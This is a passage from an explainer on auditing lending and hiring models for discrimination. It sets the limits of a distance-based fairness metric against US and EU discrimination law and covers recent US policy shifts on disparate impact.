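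HFM does not detect this model's discrimination, whether the auditor splits people by race, by sex or into all four groups. With both attributes deleted, an approved Black man has an approved white woman as an exact counterpart, and a refused Black woman has a refused white man, so every nearest distance under the predictions is zero. Discriminative risk is also zero if the auditor changes both attributes at once, because a Black man then becomes a white woman, whom the model also approves. Changing one attribute at a time would reveal the discrimination.

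### Explaining the result, and gaming it

Judges and journalists can understand that a lender approves 50% of men and 30% of women. An HFM of −0.004 means nothing to most people, and even a specialist needs to know the scale of the distances to interpret it. But distances can also identify particular people, such as a man and a woman with nearly the same record and opposite decisions. Such a pair is easier to understand than any percentage, though it doesn't show how common such cases are. An auditor can report the approval rates together with several pairs to show both the overall gap and individual cases.

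A company can satisfy demographic parity by choosing the wrong people. Dwork and colleagues describe a firm that deliberately selects unqualified members of a minority, so that their later failure seems to justify discriminating against the rest. They also mention firms that interview enough minority candidates to pass an audit but take less care to invite the strongest ones. In another example, an advertiser shows a product to members of a minority who are likely to want it and to other people who almost certainly don't. Both groups see the advertisement equally often, but nearly everyone who responds belongs to the minority.

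A good metric fixed in advance would prevent much of this, since the company would have to treat its strongest minority candidates like similar candidates from the majority. A metric chosen afterwards gives the company more freedom than a group statistic. The company can heavily weight whichever features separate the people it approved from those it refused. If the auditor uses the maximum version of HFM, the company can also bring a high score close to zero by leaving one very unusual applicant in the file. Group-statistic audits leave some room for this too, such as in where to divide age groups. In both kinds of audit, the auditor should settle these choices before anyone has seen the model's predictions.

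## Does a distance show disparate treatment in law?

Suppose an auditor fixes the distance in advance and finds a man and a woman with nearly the same record but opposite decisions. The distance can't show by itself why the decisions differed, and a court would want to know that even though the pair looks like evidence of disparate treatment.

### What a claimant must prove in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, forbids employers to discriminate against an individual "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion issued in June, takes "because of" to mean that the employer would have acted differently if the person had belonged to another group. Since 1991 the statute has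 also covered decisions in which one of these characteristics was only part of the motive.

The clearest proof of disparate treatment is an explicit rule. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a Los Angeles city department that made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The average was accurate, and the women didn't have to prove hostility. An employer whose model takes sex as an input is open to the same objection, no matter how much that input improves the model's accuracy.

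Most claimants have no such rule to point to and must build an inference. The usual framework comes from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973).

1. The claimant shows that they were qualified and that the employer rejected them in circumstances that suggest discrimination.
2. The employer gives a legitimate reason.
3. The claimant shows that this reason is a pretext.

A comparator, meaning a similarly situated person from another group whom the employer treated better, can help with the first and third steps. Courts differ on how close the match must be, but it must include the factors that mattered to the decision. The opinion quotes an earlier case's reasoning that discrimination becomes a likely explanation once the evidence has ruled out all the legitimate ones.

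The Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that members of majority and minority groups face the same test. The direction of a disparity therefore determines who has a claim, and HFM doesn't show that direction.

A decision can also be disparate treatment when everybody gets the same outcome. The Ricci data, on which HFM scored zero, comes from a lawsuit over a promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven. White candidates did better, so the city discarded everyone's results. No distance between candidates could reveal a difference in that decision. The Supreme Court still found disparate treatment in 2009, because the city had based its decision on race without strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

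### Direct discrimination in the European Union

The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation" on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Other directives apply similar definitions to sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. The words "would be" mean that the other person can be hypothetical. Claimants don't have to prove intent, and once they establish facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must prove that there was none.

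Indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, is lawful if the rule that causes it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination has no such general defence, so whether using a proxy is lawful can depend on which kind of discrimination it counts as.

A 2015 case about electricity meters shows that discrimination through a proxy can count as direct. A Bulgarian company had put the meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, but below two metres elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had done it because most residents were Roma, and left that question to the Bulgarian court. The claimant, a shopkeeper in the district, was not Roma herself. An auditor who compared Roma with non-Roma residents of the district would have found no difference, because the meters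 were high for both.

EU law also treats discrimination over pregnancy as direct sex discrimination, with no need for a male comparator. If an auditor deletes sex from the records but leaves a column for pregnancy, every pregnant applicant will be a nonzero distance from every man. That distance seems to justify different treatment that the law forbids.

### Which results resemble a comparator?

Changing only the sensitive attribute in a record comes closest to a legal test. It works like matched-pair testing, in which investigators send out two applicants of different races with equivalent histories. If the decision changes, the attribute caused the change, but the test misses discrimination through proxies.

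Near neighbours with opposite decisions resemble real comparators, and American bank examiners have long made a similar comparison by hand. Under federal procedures from 2009, they were to look for refused applicants from a protected group who seemed at least as well qualified as approved applicants from outside it. An ordinary distance can't show whether a refused applicant meets that test, because it is the same whether the applicant is slightly better or slightly worse qualified than the approved one.

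A lender could also reply that the two applicants differed on something the distance ignored, such as a late payment. The auditor can prepare for this by building the distance from the lender's own written criteria. If near neighbours still received opposite decisions, those decisions would be hard to reconcile with the lender's stated reasons, which would help show pretext.

Two similar applicants can fall on opposite sides of a cutoff without discrimination, so it is more informative to check which group is refused more often across many pairs. Suppose the auditor finds 40 pairs, each with a red and a blue applicant who have nearly the same record but opposite decisions. If group made no difference, the blue applicant would be refused in about 20 pairs, and the probability of 32 or more would be about 1 in 11,000. This calculation assumes that nobody appears in two pairs and that the small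 remaining differences don't consistently favour one group.

A transport match, such as the pairs in FlipTest, is a weaker comparator because the two people may not be similar. In the earlier hiring example, the model rejected woman B and hired her match, man E, who had twice her experience. To answer her complaint, the employer would only have to point to that difference. Man D has a better complaint, since the model rejected him and hired a less experienced woman with longer hair. But the model would have hired him if his hair had been as long as hers, so he would probably have to show that the employer used hair length in order to favour women.

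The hypothetical comparator in EU law doesn't solve this problem, because a court changes the group but keeps the relevant circumstances the same, while transport changes the circumstances too.

A distance between whole groups doesn't identify anyone whom the model treated worse, so it can't serve as a comparator. It could at most support a claim that discrimination was an employer's regular practice. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that statistics, considered with other facts such as personal experiences, may establish an initial case of this kind. A gap in hiring rates would usually be better evidence for such a claim, because its margin of error is easy to calculate.

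### The statistics that rules name

The best-known statistic in American discrimination law is the four-fifths rule, from federal agencies' 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate for any group below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact.

Suppose an employer hires 48 of 120 men (40%) and 21 of 70 women (30%). The ratio is 30/40 = 0.75, so the employer fails the four-fifths rule. Hiring two more women would raise the ratio to 0.82. With so few applicants, a gap at least as large as the original would arise by chance about one time in six, and the guidelines allow for statistical significance as well as the ratio.

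The ratio can give a different impression from the demographic parity gap.

| Men hired | Women hired | Demographic parity gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 10 points | 0.75 |
| 90% | 80% | 10 points | 0.89 |
| 5% | 3% | 2 points | 0.60 |

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies a similar calculation to automated hiring tools. Employers must obtain an independent audit no more than a year before using such a tool, and publish a summary. The audit reports an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median. If 55% of men and 45% of women score above it, the women's ratio is 0.82, regardless of how far below the median the other women scored.

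Auditors must also calculate the ratio for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. These ratios would expose the previous section's model, which approved only Black men and white women. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool cannot fail the audit.

The EU's AI Act does not specify a statistic for measuring discrimination. Its rules for high-risk systems cover tools for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. As adopted in 2024, the Act allows providers to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin for this purpose, under strict conditions. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest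 for hiring and credit tools, so the text in force may give a different date.

None of these rules requires a manifold distance or a transport match, and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion doesn't discuss either. A court or regulator may have used one elsewhere, but an auditor can't cite these rules as precedent for using one.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules (Executive Order 14281, summarised in Holland & Knight's *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, 2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that disparate-impact liability violates equal treatment by requiring organisations to rebalance outcomes along racial lines. Several agencies have since changed their rules or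 policies.

- Recipients of federal money: the Justice Department rescinded parts of its rules in December 2025. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported a similar change for schools in July. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes another for health care.
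- Credit: the CFPB's rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.
- Housing: HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed in January to remove its disparate-impact rule. The Supreme Court recognised such claims under the Fair Housing Act itself in 2015.
- Consumer protection: the Federal Trade Commission has said it will no longer bring disparate-impact cases, as reported in Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

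The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines on employee selection are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination. On its reading, an employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, while the claimant must prove that this specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause less disparity.

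The guidelines were still in effect when the opinion appeared. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has put rescinding them on its agenda. The National Law Review describes this as a statement of intent, not a change in the law. In October, a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines was at the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

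### Does evidence about individuals matter more now?

In credit, a distance probably does show disparate treatment. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to focus their compliance programmes on disparate treatment and proxy discrimination. If a claimant can no longer rely on a gap in approval rates alone, pairs of similar applicants with opposite decisions become more useful as evidence.

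But the same advice tells lenders to keep doing disparate-impact analysis, because they can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. In employment, Title VII hasn't changed. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) points out that the Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind federal courts and that workers can still sue. Group statistics therefore still matter legally, although Reed Smith's *DOJ Shifts Stance on Disparate Impact* predicts that some employers will be tempted to calculate fewer of them.

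A group of former EEOC leaders makes a stronger objection in a statement that Husch Blackwell summarises. They call disparate-impact protections "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check whether automated tools create unjustified barriers. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the agency, says in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the legal question should be whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. Comparing neighbours can't answer that question, as shown by the lender that refused every self-employed applicant for no good reason.

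Evidence about individuals can't fully replace disparate impact, because it doesn't establish intent. Suppose a lender's software learns to rely on postcode and nobody notices. Comparing applicants who have the same finances but different postcodes can show that the model uses postcode, but not that anyone chose it in order to exclude a racial group. Even if the lender knew about the effect, that may not be enough to prove intent. In a 1979 constitutional case, the Supreme Court distinguished adopting a policy because of its effect on women from adopting it in spite of that effect.

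An auditor could strengthen the case by training a second model without postcode. If it predicts repayment equally well at no extra cost, and the racial disparity shrinks, the lender has no obvious business reason to keep the first model. The Office of Legal Counsel itself accepts that an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective alternative with less racial effect can support a strong inference of pretext.

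A company's response to an audit also carries legal risk. The opinion treats even race-neutral changes as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance, a position that the former EEOC leaders dispute. A correction that lowers every red applicant's score and raises every blue applicant's is harder to defend, because it explicitly classifies people by group. Removing a feature that doesn't help predict repayment is easier to justify, because the lender would have reason to do it whatever the effect on each group.
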